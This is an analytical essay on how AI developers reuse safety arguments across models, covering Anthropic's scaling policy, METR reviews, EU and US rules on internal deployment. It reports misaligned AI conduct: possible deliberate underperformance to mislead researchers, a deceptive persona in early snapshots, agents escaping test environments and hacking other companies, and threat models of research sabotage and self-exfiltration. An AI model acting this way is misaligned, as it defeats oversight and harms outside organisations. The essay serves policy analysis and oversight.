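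For a later model, the comparison usually fails because developers build new models to be more capable than old ones. The developer then has to show that model A falls short of X by more than B has improved on A, with a margin for errors in measuring both. This argument is weaker because it depends on forecasting or measuring the improvement, and it stops working once enough improvements have accumulated. Even if each new model is only 25% better than the last, the sixth successor is 3.8 times as good as the original.

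A safety argument for one model is hardest to extend to another that is better at some things and worse at others. Suppose that running a research project takes a score of at least 6 out of 10 in both programming and judgement, and that model A scores 9 in programming and 4 in judgement, while model B scores 7 and 6. Both average 6.5, but only B can run the project. The developer should therefore compare the models on whatever skill held A back. If B were no better than A at judgement, the safety argument for A would also hold for B, however well B could program.

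The argument does not extend to behaviour, because a model that is less capable than its predecessor in every respect could still be more likely to deceive its users.

### From a fixed trigger to a stated scope

Anthropic's earlier policies limited how much its models could improve before it had to assess them again. The company measured improvement partly in *effective compute*, an estimate of how much computation a model would have needed to reach its performance with a fixed set of algorithms. The Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The original 2023 policy set the time limit at three months and called for a sixfold buffer between current models and a dangerous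 level of ability.

The 2023 buffer was large enough for the interval between assessments. If a model had a sixfold buffer, a new assessment would be due when a successor reached four times its effective compute, still short of the dangerous level by a factor of 1.5. The compute rule also adapted to the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example, effective compute grows ninefold in a year at the normal pace and 81-fold at double the pace. A fourfold rise would take 7.6 months at the normal pace and 3.8 at double the pace, so assessments would become twice as frequent without any change to the policy.

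In practice the buffer was hard to apply. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it did not design its tests in one field to establish the sixfold margin, because its techniques could not give confident predictions of that kind. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead. The three-month limit also pushed teams towards frequent evaluations rather than thorough ones. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure and required a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. The new requirement better reflected what the tests could do, but it gave outsiders one less number to check.

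In 2025 Anthropic tried stating in advance which later models a safety argument would cover. Its pilot report was about sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own initiative that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and would also be very low for future models within a stated scope. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted both conclusions.

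Most of the detailed analysis concerned Opus 4, so Opus 4.1 was an early test of the reuse argument. METR agreed that Opus 4.1 fell within the scope, but relied on information that Anthropic had redacted. METR had recommended that Anthropic summarise how it ruled out dramatic differences in ability between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, and between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. In the final version, Anthropic disclosed only that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute and some details of how the two Opus models differed. METR considered the redactions justified because the details could help competitors. But the redactions removed the comparison the argument depended on, so readers who could follow the case for Opus 4 had to trust METR that it extended to Opus 4.1.

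The scope was also imprecise. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on "complex" tasks. METR wanted to know how complex, and suggested stating the claim in terms of task length. That figure would have given anyone who measured a new model's time horizon some idea of whether the old claim still covered that model.

Another claim did mention task length, but it soon went out of date. Anthropic described Opus 4 as unreliable on highly complex tasks, especially those that required it to work alone for more than tens of minutes. About a month after METR published its review on 28 October 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on METR's enlarged set of tasks. If its 80% time horizon was about a quarter as long, the ratio METR expected for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it could complete 80-minute tasks about 80% of the time.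 An argument that relied on Opus 4's unreliability would have needed a new justification for Opus 4.5.

METR also questioned whether Anthropic could trust a model's poor results. Anthropic had argued that a misaligned model would gain little by hiding its general abilities, since the company would then use it less. METR replied that such a model might want to mislead researchers about long-term trends while it waited for a more capable successor or a better opportunity. If A did this, the assessment of A would be wrong, and every later assessment that reused it would repeat the error. METR thought significant sabotage by Opus 4 was unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

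### The February report and its "less capable" models

When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The company said it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had reached its threshold for AI research, and that this required more subjective judgement than it liked. It published a report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026.

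Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) covered a wider range of dangers. For automated research, it used the most cautious form of the reuse argument. According to METR, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model". The argument required no forecast, and anyone who accepted it for Opus 4.6 had little reason to reject it for Anthropic's weaker models.

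METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about Opus 4.6. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the survey had too few respondents, too few answer options and a framing that could distort the results. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. Its argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it.

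METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. METR's own evaluations indicated that the model could not automate research in an important field, and nobody had publicly reported that it had done so.

This is a sensible way to judge a released model, because thousands of outsiders can try it on their own research, and their failure to automate that research is informative. The absence of public reports means nothing when a company keeps a model to itself. METR's endorsement of the February conclusion therefore gives little support to the method Anthropic used to reach it, and an assessment of an internal model would have to rely on that method.

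The scope's "less capable" wording also excluded Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff were using from 24 February until its announcement on 7 April. Anthropic published a separate analysis with the announcement, the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which included experience with earlier models among its evidence. Anthropic rated the risk of misaligned behaviour as very low, but higher than for previous models. The system card for Mythos Preview also had a section on how the model changed the analysis in the February report.

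Updating an old analysis in this way is better than declaring the new model similar enough, because the company has to state what has changed and decide whether the old conclusion still holds.

### Which internal models the policy covers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) made risk reports a regular requirement. It took effect on the same day that staff began using Mythos Preview. Anthropic committed to covering every publicly deployed model in the reports, but an internal model only if the company determined that it could pose significant risks "above and beyond" those of the public models.

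Version 3.4, in force from 8 July 2026, instead requires a report to cover an internal model if Anthropic determines that its risks significantly exceed those of the models in a previous risk report. The relevant risks are misalignment in high-stakes settings and automated research. Any internal model that carries out large-scale, fully autonomous research is covered automatically.

The new comparison is better in one respect, because it requires a company to compare an internal model with one it has already analysed in a risk report. Under the old wording, a company could release a powerful model and then exclude an equally risky internal one, even if it had not yet analysed either. Anthropic also can't avoid the rule by developing a series of unreleased models, each slightly stronger than the last, because the point of comparison stays fixed until it analyses one of them.

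Anthropic must publish a risk analysis without waiting for its next report when it publicly deploys a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than all the models whose risks it has already analysed in public. If an internal model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of all the models already publicly analysed, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis.

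The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly", and the 30 days start when Anthropic reaches its decision. Staff may have been using the model for some time by then. If such a rule had applied to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had made its decision on the first day of widespread use, the deadline would have been 26 March, 12 days before the company published its analysis. If it had decided two weeks later, it would have met the deadline.

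Earlier analyses count for this purpose whether they appear in system cards or risk reports. Counting a system card makes sense if it contains a serious analysis. But if it only states briefly that a model is on trend, each release can raise the baseline against which Anthropic measures the next one, and no single model may ever seem significantly more capable. The regular report limits this problem for public models because it must include all of them, though Anthropic may analyse similar models as a group if it justifies doing so.

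### Model 2 and the August report

Anthropic published its next report on 14 August 2026. According to Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), it described the company's models as of 15 July, so the information was already 30 days old, the most that version 3.4 allows. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) focused its analysis of misalignment on two models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2, and covered the others in a separate section.

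Anthropic described Model 2 as "more capable than Mythos 5 in some areas, less capable in others" and slightly more capable overall (quoted in *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a forum post about the report). Anthropic had no plans to release it, and told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models that it does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). But staff used Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data.

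The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported how Model 2 performed on CoBench, an internal test of 449 research and development problems from Anthropic's work. According to *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (吕, 2026), Anthropic estimated that a system able to replace its technical staff completely would score at least 85%.

| Model | CoBench score | Points below 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 54.8% | 30.2 |
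| Claude Mythos 5 | 50.3% | 34.7 |
| Model 2 | 62.8% | 22.2 |

On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Model 2 scored about 1.5 points above Mythos 5, with a wide margin of error. At METR's trend of 29 points a year, that is less than three weeks of progress. On CoBench, Model 2 closed more than a third of the distance between Mythos 5 and the 85% level. Whether Model 2 seems close enough to Mythos 5 to share its safety argument therefore depends heavily on the measure used. CoBench is the more relevant measure for automated research.

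Mythos 5 also scored lower than Mythos Preview on CoBench, even though it was newer and had a higher index score. The gap was 4.5 points, with a standard error of about 3.3 if each problem is an independent trial, so chance could explain it. Chance could not easily explain Model 2's 12.5-point lead over Mythos 5. Still, the order of the two Mythos models is a reason not to assume that a model with a lower overall score is weaker at everything. CoBench was the most relevant test, and its results would not have supported an argument that covered Mythos Preview because Mythos 5 was "more capable".

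Anthropic did not need the reuse argument to show that Model 2 could not replace its researchers, because it tested Model 2 directly. The model scored 22 points below the 85% that Anthropic estimates is necessary, which is fairly good evidence that it lacks the ability if that estimate is about right. Outsiders have neither the test problems nor the model to check it with. According to 吕, Anthropic also conceded that its most concrete task-based tests could no longer detect improvements, which left it with fewer ways to compare one model with the next.

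Anthropic also used earlier models as evidence about behaviour. In the August report, it argued that severe, undetected misalignment was unlikely in the models covered, partly because of its experience with prior models. But it listed as a limitation that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. This limitation is serious because experience with smaller models would be least useful if that happened. Behaviour can differ even between checkpoints of one model. When METR reviewed the 2025 pilot report, it asked Anthropic about a "deceptive AI persona" that had appeared in early snapshots.

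The August report raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low because incidents in cybersecurity tests had increased Anthropic's uncertainty. In the September system card for the 5.1 models, Anthropic cited this reasoning and gave the same rating to a model that the report did not cover. A higher risk rating is easier to extend to new models than a lower one, since whatever made Anthropic less sure about its July models was also a reason for caution about their successors, whether or not the successors had changed much.

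The report's conclusions also cover only the dangers that Anthropic assessed. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found it odd that the company left cybersecurity out of the main threats it analysed. Mythos Preview had broken the trend in cybersecurity, so concluding that a model was much like its predecessor in automated research would have been little evidence of how dangerous it was to computer networks.

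### What METR's reviews found

METR reviewed two parts of the August report, and both reviews affect how far its conclusions can extend to later models. On 20 October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment case. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training.

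The reason a model's risk is low matters more for the next model than for the one under review. If the risk were low because Anthropic had a dependable way to train well-behaved models, a more capable successor might also behave well. But if the risk is low because the model's abilities are limited, a successor can be expected to overcome that limit. A verdict of "low" could therefore last for several generations or for only a few months, and METR's review points towards the shorter period.

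The 5 November review dealt with automated research. METR accepted that the July models posed a low risk but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold. It had read the private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less confident than in the public one. By Brinsa's account, Anthropic acknowledged in public that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

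METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Outsiders can expect the conclusion to hold for a while if the factor is safely below two, but at 1.97 a 2% increase is enough to change it, and the company's next model might bring that increase.

The reuse argument cannot show that this threshold hasn't been crossed. The threshold concerns how fast Anthropic's models are improving, which depends on the company's staff, computing power and methods as well as the abilities of any one model. Even if Anthropic's latest model were no more capable than Mythos 5, the company could be making progress twice as fast as before.

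The threshold also changed. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of AI progress from 2018 to 2024 into one. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in AI's overall capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Version 3.4 added that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if it was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI. Anthropic said it wanted to detect the start of self-reinforcing progress, which would accelerate further. These clarifications are defensible, but the last one took effect a week before the date that the August report covered, so "below the threshold" had a somewhat different meaning in August than in February.

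### How quickly a margin disappears

METR's November review appeared 113 days after 15 July. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5, the 5.1 models and Opus 5.5, and Claude Fable 5.2 followed four days later. A simple illustration shows how much such a delay can matter. Suppose that a company's best model has a time horizon of 10 hours when the company assesses it, and that models become dangerous at 40 hours. Both figures are chosen for the example and do not describe any of Anthropic's models. If the company's best horizon doubles every d months, the time left before it reaches a limit L from a starting horizon h is

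d × log₂(L/h).

Going from 10 hours to 40 takes two doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the rate Kinniment and colleagues estimated for public models, the company has 7.2 months. A delay of 113 days, or about 3.7 months, takes up about half of that time. If progress is twice as fast, each doubling takes 1.8 months and the same delay takes up all of it. This concern is not purely hypothetical, because METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, although that estimate was on a different scale.

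| Time since the assessed date | Best horizon, doubling every 3.6 months | Best horizon, doubling every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days, the oldest that information in a new report may be | 12 hours | 15 hours |
| 113 days, as with METR's November review | 20 hours | 42 hours |
| 7 months, just before the next report at the latest | 38 hours | 148 hours |

While reviewers work, the danger grows mainly because of newer models. The assessed model itself becomes more dangerous only if people find better ways to use it. When the review appears, it can still be correct about the July models, but it no longer applies to the models the company is using.

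The last row follows from the policy's limits. A report may describe models as of 30 days before publication, and the next report may be six months away, so an argument may have to cover seven months of normal progress. At the slower pace, the starting margin has to be a factor of about 3.9, so a fourfold margin is just enough. A fourfold margin is far too small at the faster pace, which requires a factor of about 15.

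Measurement error can use up the margin before any time has passed. The upper end of METR's interval for GPT-5 was about twice the central estimate. If the model in this example really had a horizon of 20 hours, only one doubling would remain, and the 113-day delay would use all of it even at the slower pace.

The requirement for extra analyses could prevent this, depending on what "significantly more capable" means. If Anthropic counted one doubling of the time horizon as significant, it would have to analyse a public model that reached 20 hours, with half the margin left. If it waited for two doublings, the analysis would not start until the model reached the limit. Publishing a figure for this trigger would restore the main advantage of the old fourfold rule, even if Anthropic had to revise the figure as its tests improved.

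### Why Anthropic reports at intervals

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months instead of with each release. It wants the reports to be more thorough than its system cards and to remain applicable for several months. It allowed the 30-day gap so that authors would not have to include very recent changes at short notice. It gave a similar reason in 2024 for replacing the three-month limit on assessments, which had left teams too little time to improve their methods.

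These are good reasons, especially when releases are frequent. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic released the 5.1 models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 within about ten weeks. A full report on each would probably have repeated most of the previous one and left little time for the difficult parts.

Another advantage of periodic reports is that they can cover internal models. Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2, so an assessment tied to public release would never have covered it, but a report on every model the company was using on a given date could.

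The drawback is that the information becomes outdated. Mowshowitz commented that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while. The external review of the August report added a much longer delay. Of the 113 days, 30 passed before Anthropic published the report and 83 between publication and METR's review. Starting the review earlier would have helped more than dropping the 30-day allowance.

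Anthropic's policy did not require an outside review of the August report, because the company had not concluded that any of its models crossed the threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a formal role in Anthropic's governance, could have requested one but did not. To Anthropic's credit, METR's reviews went further than the policy required.

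### A threshold based on expected models

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and said it had not relied on observations of current ones. The policy allows this because the threshold applies if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress.

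In the February report, the company reasoned from a strong model to weaker ones, which is the usual way to reuse a safety argument. In the filing, it did the reverse and based a present decision on models it did not yet have. This works better for a warning, because a company that waits until it has observed a doubling may need several models to distinguish it from a single jump, and by then it will have used those models in its research.

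A company can also deal with the delay in the illustration by acting when it expects a model to cross the limit, before one does. With a limit of 40 hours and a doubling time of 1.8 months, a company that wants 113 days for an outside review has to act when its best model reaches about 10 hours, or sooner if it expects the pace to increase. The forecast may be wrong, but a false alarm mostly leads to extra scrutiny, while a missed warning could leave a dangerous model in use without adequate review.

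The announcement's requirements for Anthropic are less clear. The policy requires an external review when a heavily redacted report covers a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that it concludes has crossed the threshold for automated research. The more natural reading is that this requirement now applies, because under the policy the whole threshold, including an expected doubling, is meant to reflect that definition. But if Anthropic has crossed the threshold because of models that do not exist yet, it could argue that none of its current models is highly capable.

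On that reading, reviewers of the next heavily redacted report will receive a version redacted only where the law requires it or where Anthropic needs to protect its legal rights. Anthropic will ask them to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving it. If they receive it on the day of publication and meet that deadline, their comments will appear at most 60 days after the date the report covers. In the illustration, a 60-day delay would use about a quarter of the margin at the slower pace and a little over half at the faster one.

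## Rules in Europe and the United States on unreleased and similar models

Anthropic decides for itself whether a new model is close enough to one it has already assessed. In the European Union, a developer that uses such a comparison to avoid some of its duties must meet written conditions and justify the comparison to a regulator. The conditions are in a code of practice that independent experts wrote to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains the chapter on safety and security, and *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the full text on an unofficial website.

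According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that signs and follows it can show that it complies with the Act. The Commission's powers to demand information, get access to models or order a recall began on 2 August 2026, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains.

### When one model can stand in for another

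The Code relaxes some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The developer makes the comparison separately for each *systemic risk*, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, so a model can qualify for one risk but not another. The Code names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

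A model normally becomes a reference by going through the Code's full risk assessment. The developer must have judged its risks acceptable and sent a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. The developer must also know enough about the reference model and have "no other reasonable grounds to believe" that its risks are unacceptable. The Code assumes that companies know enough about their own models.

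The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The developer does not foresee "any materially different systemic risk scenario" for the new model.
- Its scores on light-weight benchmarks are "all lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" the reference model's. The benchmarks must cover both general ability and the skills relevant to the risk. The developer may disregard a minor increase that does not materially raise the risk.
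- There are no known differences in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably cause "a material increase in the systemic risk", and no other reasonable grounds to suspect one.

The developer must allow for measurement error and missing information with "a sufficiently wide safety margin". The Code also specifies that such comparisons are between single versions of a model, so it is not enough for two versions to share a name, as the two versions of o3 did.

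The word "all" makes this test stricter than a comparison of overall scores. Anthropic's Model 2 was better than Mythos 5 in some areas and worse in others. A model like that would fail the test for any risk that depended on areas where it was materially better.

The Code is more lenient with older models. A model that was on the market before the Code came out on 10 July 2025 can serve as a reference without the full assessment. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models from before August 2025 into compliance, so a developer could use an older model as evidence that another is safe before having to show that the older model is safe. This matters little for new flagship models, which score far above anything from mid-2025, but it could help a developer that releases a small, cheap model.

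### The duties the comparison removes

| Duty under the Code | Ordinary model | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Independent external evaluation | Required for each risk, unless the developer looks for qualified evaluators and finds none | Not required for that risk |
| Free access for external evaluators after release | Required, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Not required for that risk |
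| Updated Model Report at least every six months | Required for the developer's most capable released models, with some exceptions | Not required if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| Public summary of the Model Report | Required where necessary to assess or reduce the risks | Not required |

The developer still has to evaluate the model itself, report serious incidents and send the AI Office a Model Report explaining how both models meet the conditions. The AI Office can challenge a weak comparison, but outsiders may never see it because the developer does not have to publish a summary. This is a poor combination because the exemption also removes the external evaluators best placed to notice a mistake.

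The rule still has a good purpose. Evaluators are scarce, and the Code suggests giving them at least 20 business days for most tests, twice what METR had for recent Claude models. Repeating that work for every trivial update would leave less time for models that are really new.

### One update that passes and one that should not

Suppose a developer has fully assessed a model and then trains it briefly to follow formatting instructions better. The updated model's general score falls slightly, its success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark falls from 40% to 39%, and its biology score does not change. It has the same tools and safeguards, and the developer foresees no new way for it to cause harm. The updated model should pass for cyber offence and biological weapons, but it would need suitable benchmark results for manipulation and loss of control to pass for those as well.

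Even this easy case needs more testing than the phrase "light-weight benchmarks" suggests. If the cybersecurity benchmark has 400 tasks, the developer runs each model once on each task, and the results are independent, a measured fall of one point is compatible with a true rise of almost six. Narrowing the uncertainty to one point either way would take more than 18,000 independent trials per model. The developer needs fewer trials if it compares the models task by task, since much of the variation comes from the tasks themselves.

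If Anthropic had proposed the newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview as similarly safe, with the early checkpoint as the reference, the proposal should have failed for cyber offence. The newer checkpoint did better in AISI's simulated attacks, though the small number of attempts left some doubt about how much it had improved. Under the Code, that doubt counts against the exemption, because the developer has to leave a safety margin. The newer checkpoint would need a full assessment for cyber offence, though it might still qualify as similarly safe for manipulation.

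A difference in safeguards can also rule out the exemption, even when the underlying models are identical. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. If Fable 5 is the reference model, Mythos 5 should not qualify for the exemption on cyber offence, whatever its benchmark scores, although Fable 5 could qualify if Mythos 5 were the reference.

The benchmark condition has two weaknesses. First, if both models reach the maximum score, they count as "equal" however much better the new one is. The Code requires benchmarks that are at least state of the art, which should exclude saturated ones, but the AI Office would have to insist on this. Second, minor increases can accumulate, because the appendix does not expressly stop a developer from using an exempt model as the reference for the next one. Ten updates that each added one point could raise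 the score by ten points with no external evaluation since the first model. To prevent this, the developer could always compare a new model with the last one that was externally evaluated.

### If the comparison later fails

If the reference model loses its status, for instance because new evidence shows its risks are unacceptable, the developer has six months either to find another reference model that supports the comparison or to complete every assessment and duty it had skipped.

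Six months is long enough for a developer to replace a model before its overdue evaluation takes place. Anthropic, for example, released Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 within five months in 2026. A shorter deadline for the external evaluation alone would reduce this problem without requiring the developer to redo everything at once.

If the reference model is still sound but the exempt model turns out to be more capable than its developer thought, the six-month limit does not apply. The developer must instead update the Model Report within "a reasonable amount of time" if its justification has been "materially undermined". If the developer changes a released model enough to require an update, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed version.

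### Why release may be too late

These rules mostly take effect when a developer releases a model. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, argues that this is the wrong time for some of the worst risks. Crash tests before sale make sense for cars because a car mainly endangers people once someone drives it, but a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company.

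METR described three ways this could happen. Thieves could steal the model's weights. Employees could misuse the model, or a few people could secretly decide how to use it. The model could also pursue goals nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's computers, perhaps even during training. Theft is the hardest of these to undo. A company can end misuse by switching the model off, but the stored weights are still worth stealing.

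METR still thought testing before release was necessary because it can prevent harm by outside users. METR wanted companies to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest, forecast what their next models could do, secure model weights before training stronger models, and disclose their policies for unreleased models.

In April 2025 Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research developed the argument further. They were most concerned that a misaligned system that helps with AI research could influence its successors until people lose control, and that a company with much stronger AI than anyone else could gain great power without the public noticing.

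Much of this was a prediction in early 2025. By late 2026 there was direct evidence that a model's unintended behaviour could cause harm before its release. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complained that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". These incidents support METR's view that testing and internal use can endanger outsiders. They provide little evidence about the concentration of power, which remains a plausible concern but has no comparable case.

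### Three gaps in the law

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how four laws and proposals from 2025 treat models that companies use only internally, and finds three gaps.

One problem is that a law may apply when a company "deploys" a model but leave unclear whether use by the company's own staff counts. The boundary is hard to draw because the same work can be both research and ordinary business. For example, an AI agent that writes training code for the next model is doing a useful job while its developers learn how to improve the agent.

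The laws also rely on assessments at fixed moments, even though an internal model can change every day. Customers expect a product to stay much the same between releases, but a company can keep training its internal model, give it new tools or connect it to other models. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and changes daily throughout February. If each change looks minor, the company may never have to reassess the system.

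The last gap is that a regulator may not know an internal model exists, whereas users, journalists and competitors examine a released one. A regulator has to know about a model before it can demand the documents that would show whether the law covers it. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site.

Their clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed in 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill would require developers of the largest models to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before release. It defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. A company that ignored the testing requirement could therefore use a model internally for years without breaching the ban on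 deployment, and the department might never find out.

### What existing laws require

The table compares the EU's rules with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most duties in the two state laws apply to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
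| Main trigger | Placing a model on the EU market | Giving a third party access to a new frontier model | The same, if the model has a connection to New York |
| Internal use | Covered for models within the Act's scope, but the scope is uncertain | Developers must assess the risks and review them before using a model "extensively" | The same |
| Main report to the regulator | Detailed Model Report to the AI Office | Confidential summary of risks from internal use, to the Office of Emergency Services | Confidential summary, to an office in the Department of Financial Services |
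| How often | Before release, then at least every six months for the most capable models | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months |
| Serious incidents | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

The state laws address internal use more directly than the EU's, but neither defines "extensively". The word could refer to the number of staff, the amount of computation or how much the company relies on the results. Anthropic's own rule for internal models leaves a similar judgement to the company.

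Quarterly summaries can also arrive after a model has been announced. Mythos Preview was announced 42 days after staff first used it. If a company starts using a model on a random day and reports every three months, the chance that a report falls due within 42 days is only 46%. The summary need not include test results, and Kwon and Casper point out that neither state has a way to verify it. California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it can enforce this only if someone discovers that a statement is false or misleading.

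Unlike California, New York requires developers to register and to renew every two years, so its regulator knows whom to ask about models but not which models each developer has. California protects employees who report dangers and requires developers to give them an anonymous way to report internally, which New York does not. An employee may be the only person who can tell the state that a summary left out an important model.

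Illinois addressed the lack of verification when it enacted SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, called it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. They could check what a company reports about internal use if auditors can see the records of its unreleased models.

Europe's regulator, the AI Office, can learn more about a developer's future models than US states can. A Model Report must describe how the developer uses the model to build other models, how it plans to improve the model over the next six months, and how more advanced models may differ. But a developer must submit this report only for a model it places on the market. For a purely internal model, the AI Office mostly receives a general description of the company's safety procedures and reports of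 serious incidents.

### Does the EU Act cover internal models?

For general-purpose models, the Act's main provision on scope refers only to placing a model on the market, but Kwon and Casper argue that internal use can also bring a model within the Act. Under Article 3(11), a company puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for its "own use". Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, treats a model as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A coding agent with access to the company's files would probably be such a system.

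The same recital weakens this argument by exempting a company's own model if the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The exemption would cover a model that drafts office memos, but arguably not one that writes much of the code for the next commercial release, because the company needs that work to provide its product. Recitals guide courts but do not bind them, so the question will remain open until the Commission or a court settles it.

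Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts systems and models made solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

These exemptions were disputed in autumn 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers thought the research exemption put such testing outside the Act.

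The lawyers have a good case where a company tests a new model that nobody yet uses for ordinary work, because that is plainly testing before release. Article 2(8) does not protect "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose. An agent that escapes by accident and attacks a real company is certainly operating outside the laboratory, but it fits that definition poorly.

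The exemption looks much weaker once staff rely on the model. Kwon and Casper read Article 2(8) as covering only what happens before a model is deployed, even internally, and they think speeding up commercial model development is not purely scientific research. An exemption for testing before release would also not cover tests of a model already on sale. A successful defence under the Act would not make the break-ins lawful, because Article 2(8) requires testers to follow other EU law.

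If the lawyers are right, the Act gives the Commission least control over the period that worried METR most. The Code partly fills this gap for companies that sign it. They promise to assess risks throughout a model's life and to continue developing or using it only if the risks are acceptable. The Code's definition of "use" includes use by the developer itself. But the Code helps companies comply with the Act and cannot extend the Act to models outside its scope.

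### The bills before Congress

Pressure for stricter American rules grew in September 2026. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations wrote to the Senate asking for mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026), a Democratic senator from California, supported putting independent monitors inside AI companies, several of which are based in the state.

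By 4 December there were three main proposals, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in who would do the testing and when:

- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards.
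- Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing.
- The revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act deals most directly with the gaps in current law. Evaluators who work inside a company can learn that a model exists without waiting for a report, and tests before internal use come early enough to affect research. The bill would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research.

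Approval before release helps prevent misuse by customers, but it does little about internal risks. It could also widen the gap between internal and public models, as Anthropic's delay with Mythos Preview did. A regulator could avoid this by starting its review when the developer's staff begin using the model.

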